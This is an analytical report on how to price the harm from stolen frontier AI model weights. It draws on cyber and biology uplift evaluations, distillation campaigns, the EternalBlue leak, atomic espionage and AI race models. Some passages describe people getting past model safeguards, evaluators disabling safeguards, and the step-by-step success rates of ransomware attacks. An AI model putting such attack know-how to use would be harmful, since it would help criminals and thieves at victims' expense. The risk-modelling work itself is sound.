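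The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that evaluators gave each model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code and measured how far it got in exploiting them. The leading American models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, but it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

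The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the scores are close to what a thief could expect from a stolen copy. For the hardest exploits, the lag could not yet be measured, because no open-weight model had caught up with any closed model that could carry them out. AISI had similarly warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict when open-weight models would match the April 2026 jump in cyber skills by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

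Unreleased models are harder still to assess, because outsiders may not know that they exist. If the developer decides never to release a model, there is also no release date against which to measure how much sooner a thief gained access. Banerjee thinks the best thing for a lagging country to steal is a model that speeds up AI research, because it could help that country catch up in AI.

### Distillation brings the date forward

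Some developers may be catching up partly by distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of collecting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They write that such companies need significantly less time and money to develop a frontier model, but their summary doesn't give the time saved in months.

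They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5. Z.AI had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's account of the advisory, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Tom's Hardware notes that several Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The agencies also made at least one mistake. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates its release to 29 September 2025. The agencies' general claim is still plausible. If it is right, people will get an equal model sooner without stealing one, so a theft brings access forward by fewer months.

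Distillation probably helps less with dangerous skills than with general ones. An imitator can learn only from the answers it receives, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests this as one reason Kimi K3 did much worse at exploits than on general benchmarks. That explanation is unproven, since Moonshot may have put less effort into those skills. But if it is correct, stolen weights are worth most for the uses that a developer tries hardest to block. Outsiders also can't distil an unreleased model, because they can't query it.

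Developers can also interrupt distillation. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI says it detected a campaign, beginning on 1 July 2026, in which thousands of users tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI says it had shut the campaign down completely by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot. It recorded up to 16,000 of the requests on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out, so those requests cannot have helped to train the version released that month. A thief with the weights could query the model for as long as they liked and see all of its reasoning.

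Better defences against distillation therefore make the weights more worth stealing. If they lengthen the lag from four months to nine, a theft on release day gives the thief access nine months sooner instead of four, and the same measure against theft averts more harm.

### Does the cost of running a model protect it?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) gives a reason to worry less about stolen weights. Many models give better answers when they use more inference, which is the computing a model does each time it works on a request. A developer can therefore improve results by using more computing per answer instead of training a larger model.

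Ord imagines that training stays at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the inference used for each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he says has been falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost much more than the training saved for anyone using the model on the scale of today's leading ones. Ord concludes that securing the weights becomes less important under these conditions.

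The conditions have not held so far. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶, about 24 times as many. Epoch AI labels the second figure speculative, but training compute would still have grown even if the true figure were much lower. Ord also discusses a different future in which developers use the extra inference during training to improve the model itself. Someone who stole the weights would then benefit from that spending too.

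Even under Ord's conditions, the argument applies mainly to thieves who want to use the model heavily. In AISI's tests, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices, so a gang could make 1,000 attempts for $85,000. Ord notes that someone could use 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks, although current methods often stop benefiting well before that point. A network attack attempt with that much inference would cost $8.5 million, which is too much for most gangs but affordable for many states. A thief's costs might be higher than list prices because it would lack the developer's economies of scale, or lower because list prices may include a profit.

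Heavy use of a stolen model would take a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its median researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and its 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth. A state that gave 1,000 researchers the median amount would use $600 million worth of computing in 250 working days. Most countries could not spare that much, but one that already owned large data centres could if it took chips away from other work.

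The cost of running a stolen model limits access most after a public leak, because few of the people who have the files can afford to use them fully. It does much less to stop a rich state, or a gang that needs the model for one valuable break-in. A thief would have little reason to use a stolen model that is expensive to run for routine tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download.

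### One theft, several states

A state that steals a model may later pass it on. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about suppliers, which Pakistan used to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. An analyst estimating in 1976 who would gain access would probably have listed only Pakistan, but from the late 1980s Khan's network sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

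An estimate of the harm from a theft should account for others who may later get the model from the thief. For example, the analyst could assign a 10% chance to the thief sharing the copy with an ally within six months. Someone else may also steal the copy from the thief, whose security could be worse than the developer's.

Stolen model weights differ from stolen centrifuge designs in how long they stay useful and in the equipment needed to use them. Iran received its first designs more than a decade after Khan left the Netherlands, and they were still useful, whereas a model that old would be worthless. If published models catch up with the stolen one within nine months, a buyer gains nothing unless the thief passes the weights on before then.

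Khan's customers also had to make or buy thousands of precise parts. Libya spent years buying them and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003, shortly after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Someone who buys weights can use them the same day, provided they have the chips. Governments can count and intercept chips much as they did centrifuge parts, and the United States already restricts their export. But a buyer can rent chips in another country, which was never possible with a centrifuge plant. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies have long rented computing power elsewhere in Asia, and that the Commerce Department has only recently tightened its rules on the practice.

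## How can misuse of a stolen model be priced?

An analyst who knows how many months of access a theft adds can turn them into money by estimating how much more often harmful events would happen in that time and what each would cost:

price of misuse = added access in years × extra harmful events per year × loss per event

Suppose a stolen model lets a gang break into ten more companies a year than it otherwise would, and this advantage lasts six months. If each break-in costs $1 million, the price of the misuse is 0.5 × 10 × $1 million, or $5 million. When there are too many events to count, the analyst can instead use the percentage rise in a whole class of losses.

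The formula works for a gang that attacks every week, because a higher rate of attacks for six months means more attacks in total. It overstates the harm from someone who plans a single attack and would otherwise have carried it out once somebody published an equally capable model, because the theft only makes that attack happen sooner. It can also understate the harm, because malware planted or a pathogen grown during those six months may do damage later.

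Misuse is the easiest part of the harm to price. Victims and insurers record what cyberattacks cost, economists have estimated the cost of pandemics, and deaths can be priced using the value of a statistical life (VSL). There is much less evidence about how many more of these events a stolen model would cause.

### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

The most detailed attempt to estimate that term is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the non-profit SaferAI. It presents nine risk models, each for one kind of attack. The attacks range from amateurs changing the bank details on a company's invoices to a state's best hackers stealing designs from a weapons maker. The others are data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen logins, floods of traffic that knock websites offline, ransomware against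 small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power utilities.

In each risk model, the yearly harm is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Murray and colleagues first estimate these factors without AI. Their most detailed example is a gang that breaks into a small company, copies its files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

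To count the gangs, they start from about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assume that 200 of these are teams of about ten people, 80 of those teams attack companies of the right size, 32 of those both copy and encrypt files, and about 10 of those get in through a flaw in a public-facing website or device. Some of these fractions come from industry surveys and others are guesses. They estimate that a gang makes 150 attempts a year based on its working hours, or 350 to 400 based on its successes and need for income, and settle on 200.

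The chance of success comes from splitting the attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. In this example nine steps can fail. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running its software, then a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and so on until it has encrypted the files. It must succeed at every step, so the chances multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since roughly 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is $550,000. Rounding the damage to $0.8 million gives

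10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The next task is to estimate how AI changes each factor. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that reports of AI incidents are too scarce to provide these estimates, so Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks of hacking skill instead. They asked nine cybersecurity experts questions such as how likely the gang would be to gain administrator rights if its AI could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers, and then answered again.

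This takes a lot of work, as the ransomware example alone needs 50 estimates from each expert. The human experts therefore covered only that example. For the other eight risk models, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates, playing five different security specialists. It also estimated the ransomware example for comparison. A computer then drew 100,000 random combinations from the simulated experts' ranges, with these results for yearly losses:

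| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high estimate in the first row is about 200 times the low one, and even that range may be too narrow. The human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, sometimes over ten times as much. The most likely figure in the first row is almost the same as the $102 million without AI, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the first figure comes from random draws and the second from a single multiplication.

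The estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine risk models, and it rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think the fall is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, so it may be an artefact.

Another reason for caution is that Murray and colleagues hold defences constant, although companies that lose money to attackers usually improve their security. They also ask experts for averages, and experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when estimating them. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, there is little else to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop paper, counts this work among a small number of publications that give the field a method.

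### From AI in general to a stolen model

Murray and colleagues compare attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. But a gang that steals a frontier model would usually already have some AI, so an analyst should run the risk model twice, once with the AI the gang would otherwise have used and once with the stolen model. The difference between the two results is the effect of the theft.

The table allows a crude version of this. If the gangs would otherwise have had the AI of late 2025, and the stolen model can solve the hardest benchmark tasks, the most likely loss rises by $93 million a year, or $31 million over four months. Subtracting one most likely value from another isn't strictly valid when the ranges are so wide, but it gives a rough size. The estimate also assumes that all ten gangs have the copy. If only one does, the four-month figure drops to about $3 million.

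An estimate of the harm from a theft needs to include the chance that attackers could get past the developer's safeguards without stealing the model. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can already use everything an AI can do, because in 2025 determined people could get past most safeguards. They suggest adding the chance of doing so as another factor once safeguards improve. If a gang has a 70% chance of getting past the safeguards without stealing anything, the theft adds only 30% of the advantage that the frontier model has over the gang's next-best choice. If the chance is 10%, the theft adds 90%. Making a public service harder to misuse therefore increases the harm that a theft would add.

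Adding up the estimates from the nine risk models would not give the effect on all cybercrime either, because many common crimes fall outside all nine. Murray and colleagues had to define each attack narrowly so that experts could estimate it. An analyst who wants a total has to build many more risk models or apply a percentage to a broad class of losses.

### What the EternalBlue leak cost

Nobody has traced a loss to a stolen frontier model, but the theft of a cyberweapon called EternalBlue is well documented. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used this program to exploit a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker take over a computer without anyone clicking on a link. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some staff had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

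In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA tools for sale, but found hardly any buyers. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online for anyone to download.

The first big attack, WannaCry, came 28 days later. Hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea had combined EternalBlue with self-spreading ransomware. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded $300 or more from each victim. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program checked a web address before running and stopped if it got a reply. He registered the address the same day, which halted most of the spread.

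On 27 June, Russian military hackers released NotPetya through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their data. It spread within networks using two NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected from infected computers.

Estimates of the losses from WannaCry vary widely. Within days of the attack, Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the cost at $4 billion, and by July its estimate was $8 billion. In England, the Department of Health estimated that WannaCry cost the health service £92 million, including £19 million of lost care. Researchers at Imperial College London later put the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million and found no rise in deaths. The attackers had collected only about $140,000 in ransom by August, so a thief's earnings are a poor measure of the harm.

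The usual figure for NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, then the president's homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg. The government has not published its method. Greenberg lists losses of $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the building-materials company Saint-Gobain, $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, $188 million at the food company Mondelez and $129 million at the consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser. These total about $2.3 billion. The economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva estimated that disrupted supplies reduced the profits of the victims' customers by a further $7.3 billion, which they put at about four times the direct victims' losses. Together, these losses make the White House figure believable. Cyence's estimate in July 2017 was $850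 million, less than Merck alone eventually reported.

Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but many of the largest recorded losses fell on American, Danish and French companies with offices or suppliers there. The malware even infected Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The NSA, whose leaked exploit helped NotPetya spread, paid for almost none of this damage. Whether an American agency should count losses in Denmark is a separate question. Some of the loss would probably have happened without the leak, because NotPetya had other ways to spread and Russia's hackers had other tools.

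In early 2016, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that a leak of the exploit might cause a worldwide outbreak costing billions. Most Windows computers had the flaw it used, and it worked without any action by the victim. In 2008 the Conficker worm had used a similar flaw to infect millions of computers, even though Microsoft had released a fix weeks before the worm appeared. But no forecaster could have predicted that a researcher would find an off switch in WannaCry, or that an accounting program would carry NotPetya into the world's largest shipping company.

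A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to a $10 billion outbreak would have priced the EternalBlue leak at $1 billion. The real cost was over ten times higher, but this doesn't show that the forecast was bad. EternalBlue is famous because it did so much damage, so pricing from it alone would mean treating the worst known case as typical. WikiLeaks published documents about the CIA's hacking tools in March 2017, holding back most of the working code, and no comparable attack followed.

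The comparison with model weights is also imperfect. No one can issue a fix that makes a stolen model less capable, as Microsoft did to protect every computer that installed its update. But EternalBlue was ready to use, and a gang with a stolen model still has to find its own flaws and targets. Both attacks came within 74 days of the leak, so most of the damage can happen even if a theft adds only four months of access.

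### What a pandemic costs

The losses from Covid-19 are far larger and somewhat better studied. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost to the United States at $16 trillion: $7.6 trillion in lost output, $4.4 trillion in deaths, $2.6 trillion in lasting illness and $1.6 trillion in damage to mental health. They valued a life at $7 million and expected about 625,000 deaths. About 1.2 million Americans have died of the disease, and at the current official value of $14.2 million each, those deaths alone would come to $17 trillion.

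The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, not counting the value of lives lost. A loss of $10 trillion is therefore a low estimate for another pandemic as bad as Covid-19, and a pathogen designed to kill could do more harm.

Using records of epidemics since 1600, Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a natural pandemic as severe as Covid-19 has about a 2% chance of happening in any year. Fan, Jamison and Summers estimated in 2018 that influenza pandemics cost an average of about $500 billion a year, including the cost of deaths.

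There is no record of a deliberate pandemic. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s. It failed with both, and neither agent would have started a pandemic because they don't spread easily from person to person. An estimate of how much a stolen model raises the risk therefore has to start from a yearly chance that nobody has measured.

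### How much does AI help a novice?

The best experiment so far is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience could use a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but not AI chatbots. The other 77 could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

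Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though this could also be chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the individual steps. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

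Hong and colleagues gave participants models without the safety filters that block dangerous biological requests, which is closer to having stolen weights than to having an ordinary subscription. But, as in the cybercrime study, they compared this with having no AI. Even without a theft, a would-be attacker in 2026 could download an open-weight model, so the trial may overstate what stealing an equally good model would add.

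The models in the trial are also old by now. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave accurate advice more often. Both wrong advice and a lack of hands-on skill therefore held the novices back, and better models may reduce the first problem.

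Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, doubt that hands-on skill is much of an obstacle. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives some reason to doubt this, since 94% of the novices failed to finish the core sequence even with a fully equipped laboratory. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, get some training or recruit a biologist.

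No one seems to have published a trial with 2026 models in a real laboratory. Developers and researchers have mostly turned to cheaper tests on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for written questions and programming tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduces 100 tasks in which an AI must interpret raw results from routine experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's newest model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

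These tests can measure a model's knowledge of what to do, but the mid-2025 models also did well on biology benchmarks, and researchers could infer little from those scores about how novices would perform in the laboratory. Even a perfect trial would measure only the chance that someone who tries will succeed. Pricing misuse also requires estimates of how many people would try and how likely the result would be to spread.

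### Two worked prices

Suppose a theft gives criminals four months of added access and raises losses by 1% in a class of cybercrime that costs $100 billion a year. The misuse costs

⅓ year × 0.01 × $100 billion ≈ $0.33 billion

Now suppose that another theft, also with four months of added access, raises the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 1 in 10,000. The expected cost is the same:

⅓ year × 0.0001 × $10 trillion ≈ $0.33 billion

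| Input | Cybercrime | Pandemic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added access | 4 months | 4 months | Measured lag of open-weight models, with a fair range of three to nine months |
| Size of the loss | $100 billion a year | $10 trillion | Rough estimates of cybercrime; several studies of Covid-19 |
| Rise caused by the theft | 1% | 1 in 10,000 a year | Expert judgment on cyberattacks; no direct estimate for pandemics |

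The $100 billion is plausible for a broad class of cybercrime. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars a year for all cybercrime, while victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses in the FBI's 2024 internet crime report. Many victims never report, and companies that sell security benefit from high estimates, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

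The 1% rise is much less certain. In the ransomware example, the most likely loss rose by about 90% between the two levels of AI. If a public leak had that effect on the whole $100 billion class for four months, it would cost $30 billion. That is probably far too high, because few criminals could run the model at first and many kinds of fraud depend little on hacking skill. If a state kept its copy secret and used it only for espionage, cybercrime might not rise at all. The assumption about who steals the model therefore affects the estimate more than any refinement of the loss data would.

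The rise of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of a pandemic is an assumption, and nobody can say whether it is too high or too low. It would increase the natural yearly chance of about 2% by one part in 200. The trial of novices helps only if the analyst first guesses the chance of a deliberate pandemic without the theft. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 a year and the theft multiplies it by 1.4, the price is $0.13 billion. At the top of the trial's range, 2.62, the price is $0.54 billion, and at the bottom the theft would appear to slightly reduce the chance of a deliberate pandemic. If the starting chance is ten times higher, so are all the prices.

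An analyst should weight each price by the chance that the thief, or someone who gets the copy later, would attempt that kind of misuse. A ransomware gang, for example, is unlikely to grow viruses, so the two prices shouldn't be added in full for every theft. Even if both applied in full, the harm would be about $0.67 billion per theft. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3% would then avert about $13 million of misuse a year, and with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to $133 million a year on it.

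## How can a faster AI race be priced?

A weight theft can do harm even if nobody misuses the stolen model. It may let a rival catch up, so that the leading developer or country loses some of its lead (the time by which it is ahead of the next in AI capability). A lead brings profit and military strength, and it gives the leader time to make a dangerous model safe before a rival releases a similar one. An analyst has to price the lost profit and strength separately from the lost safety time, because one country's lost advantage is partly another's gain, while a catastrophe caused by rushed work can hurt everybody.

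### Who gains what the leader loses

Suppose a four-month lead would have earned an American developer $8 billion in extra profit, because nobody else sold anything as good. A foreign company steals the weights and starts selling access to the model. If the foreign company makes $3 billion and customers save $5 billion through lower prices, the world is no poorer. It may gain a little for a while, since more people can afford to use the model. The lasting economic harm is that developers who expect thefts have less reason to invest in the next model.

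The United States loses $8 billion minus whatever American customers save. But the developer's own lost profit belongs on the cost side of the test, so only losses to others, such as its suppliers, count as a benefit of better security.

A military lead is harder to price because nobody buys or sells one. An analyst could estimate its value from the cost of regaining it. If the United States could regain four months by spending $30 billion on data centres, then losing those months does at most $30 billion of harm, plus any harm done before the lead is regained. But extra spending can't always regain a lead, and the rival may spend more as well. If both countries spend more and neither gets ahead, their extra spending is a loss to the world rather than a transfer between them.

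The loss of time for safety is not a transfer either, because a thief that catches up does not gain the months the leader had set aside for testing. Both sides are then under pressure to release first, and if either one's model causes a catastrophe, the thief's own country may suffer too.

### What East Germany gained from its spies

The best evidence on what a country gains by stealing technology comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept an electronic index of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West sent home, and the index survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses the index to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry.

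The index lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with a date, a source and a few keywords. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industries. They then compared the flow of secrets into each industry with the change in the productivity gap between the two Germanys over the next three years. Productivity here means the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They adjusted for patents in both countries, the initial gap, and lasting differences between industries.

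More secrets were associated with a narrower gap, but this might be because the Stasi sent spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson used only the informants who were already in place in 1970, before the Stasi could have known which industries would do well later. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis. Glitz and Meyersson also found no clear effect on the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had not received the secrets.

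The size of the total effect is less certain than its direction. The 2017 working paper estimated it at 6.3 percentage points, compared with an actual productivity gap of 189% in 1989. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower without the spying, which is roughly twice the earlier effect on a common scale. Yet the estimated effect of a given increase in secrets barely changed. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of a typical difference, narrowed the gap by 6.9 points in the working paper and 7.3 points in the published version, according to ITIF (2022), an American technology-policy think tank.

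Most of the secrets did little good. Much of the gain seems to have come from the 2.8% of graded items that received the Stasi's top grade. A frontier model's weights would presumably get that grade too. Industries already close to the West German level gained most, perhaps because their engineers could understand what they received. A country with a strong AI industry may therefore get more out of a stolen model than a country without one, even though it gains fewer months. East German industries that received more secrets also applied for fewer patents afterwards, so the spying partly replaced the country's own research.

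East Germany's gain is a poor estimate of West Germany's loss. Glitz and Meyersson put the gain at about €4.6 billion for 1988 but found no measurable effect on West German productivity. The two countries' firms sold in largely separate markets, and Glitz and Meyersson note that the victim might lose more if the firms had competed. AI companies sell to many of the same customers around the world, so more of a thief's gain would probably be the leader's loss.

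### How much sooner did the Soviet Union get the bomb?

Historians have estimated how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project, which is closer to what an analyst of weight theft needs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a near copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed Moscow a detailed description of the American bomb from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it.

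In November 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995), an official American history, estimates that all the spies together saved 12 to 18 months or more. According to *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), the historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. That implies a saving of 16 to 40 months. These estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent, because the official history draws on Holloway's book.

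They are also hard to test, because the Soviet project was short of uranium as well as designs. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. According to the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, finding about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor. If uranium supply largely determined when the bomb was ready, the stolen designs mattered less. A shortage of chips could similarly limit what a country gains from stolen weights.

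Stolen information can also go unused. A British report that an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima. Disbelief would do much less to limit the harm from stolen weights, because a thief can run the model and see what it does.

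Even if the spies saved the Soviet Union 18 months, it is unclear how much that harmed the United States. The country had only nine atomic weapons in 1946 and 56 in 1948, and according to Holloway it never worked out a clear strategy for using its monopoly to win concessions. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that the West was not inclined to exploit the opportunity. An American who valued the monopoly for what the country did with it might conclude that losing it early did little harm. However, some historians argue that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. If they are right, losing those 18 months did enormous harm, because the war killed more than two million people.

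The discovery of a theft can by itself speed up a race, an effect an analyst would miss by counting only the months the thief gains. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and four days later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that order but says it did influence Truman's second directive on the weapon.

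### A race between two teams

There is no comparable record of how a lost lead affects safety, so researchers use mathematical models. In the best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

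The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.9 means a 10% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. Enmity runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The team behind can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the gap in capability. If it undercuts the leader by just enough, it wins with a safety level of almost exactly

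leader's safety − gap

which is also what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect

leader's safety × (1 − enmity)

The leader can add precautions until undercutting becomes worthwhile for the other team. Setting the two values equal gives

leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity

with complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. Suppose the gap is 0.4 and the enmity is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If a theft halves the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. A leader that is far enough ahead can lose some of its lead and remain completely safe, so the harm depends on how close the race already was. A theft could also make the teams more hostile, which would lower safety even if the gap stayed the same.

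Armstrong and colleagues then ask what happens when teams know less about each other. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
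|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and teams that know they are almost level both take risks. In the middle row, knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own makes the race safer than knowing only one's own. It makes the race more dangerous when skill matters a lot and enmity is high, as in the last row.

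An extra competitor makes disaster more likely when all the teams know each other's capabilities. With the numbers in the first row, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. A theft that brings another country into the race could therefore do harm even if the gap between the top two stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider theft, but in their model its effect seems to depend on whether the leader finds out. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the trailing team secretly steals enough to catch up with the leader. The leader still chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the thief can win by choosing one just below that. The winner changes, but the chance of disaster stays at about 50%. If the leader discovers the theft, both teams keep undercutting each other until neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. The example shows how discovering a theft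 could damage safety more than the theft itself, although no real developer would abandon all precautions.

The model can't be used to price a faster race, because its capability scale has no units. A four-month lead could be a gap of 0.4 or 0.004. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team knows exactly how much danger it accepts by skimping on safety.

Competition looks less harmful in other models. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, let teams choose between safe work and faster, unsafe work over many rounds. Teams that ignore safety win at society's expense when the prize is close, but when it is far off, there are conditions in which society would gain if teams took more risks. In older economic work on patent races, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that competitors try harder as the gap between them narrows. Their model has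 no disasters, so the extra effort only brings the invention sooner. A closer AI race might likewise bring new medicines sooner, in which case an analyst who counted only the added danger would overstate the harm.

### Would the leader have used the time well?

In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, warned in letters to AI companies that theft could erase the American lead. The case for taking this seriously is that a thief can copy in days what took the leader years to build, and that the lead is small. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in general-purpose models. A stolen model that is good at AI research could also help the thief build the next one.

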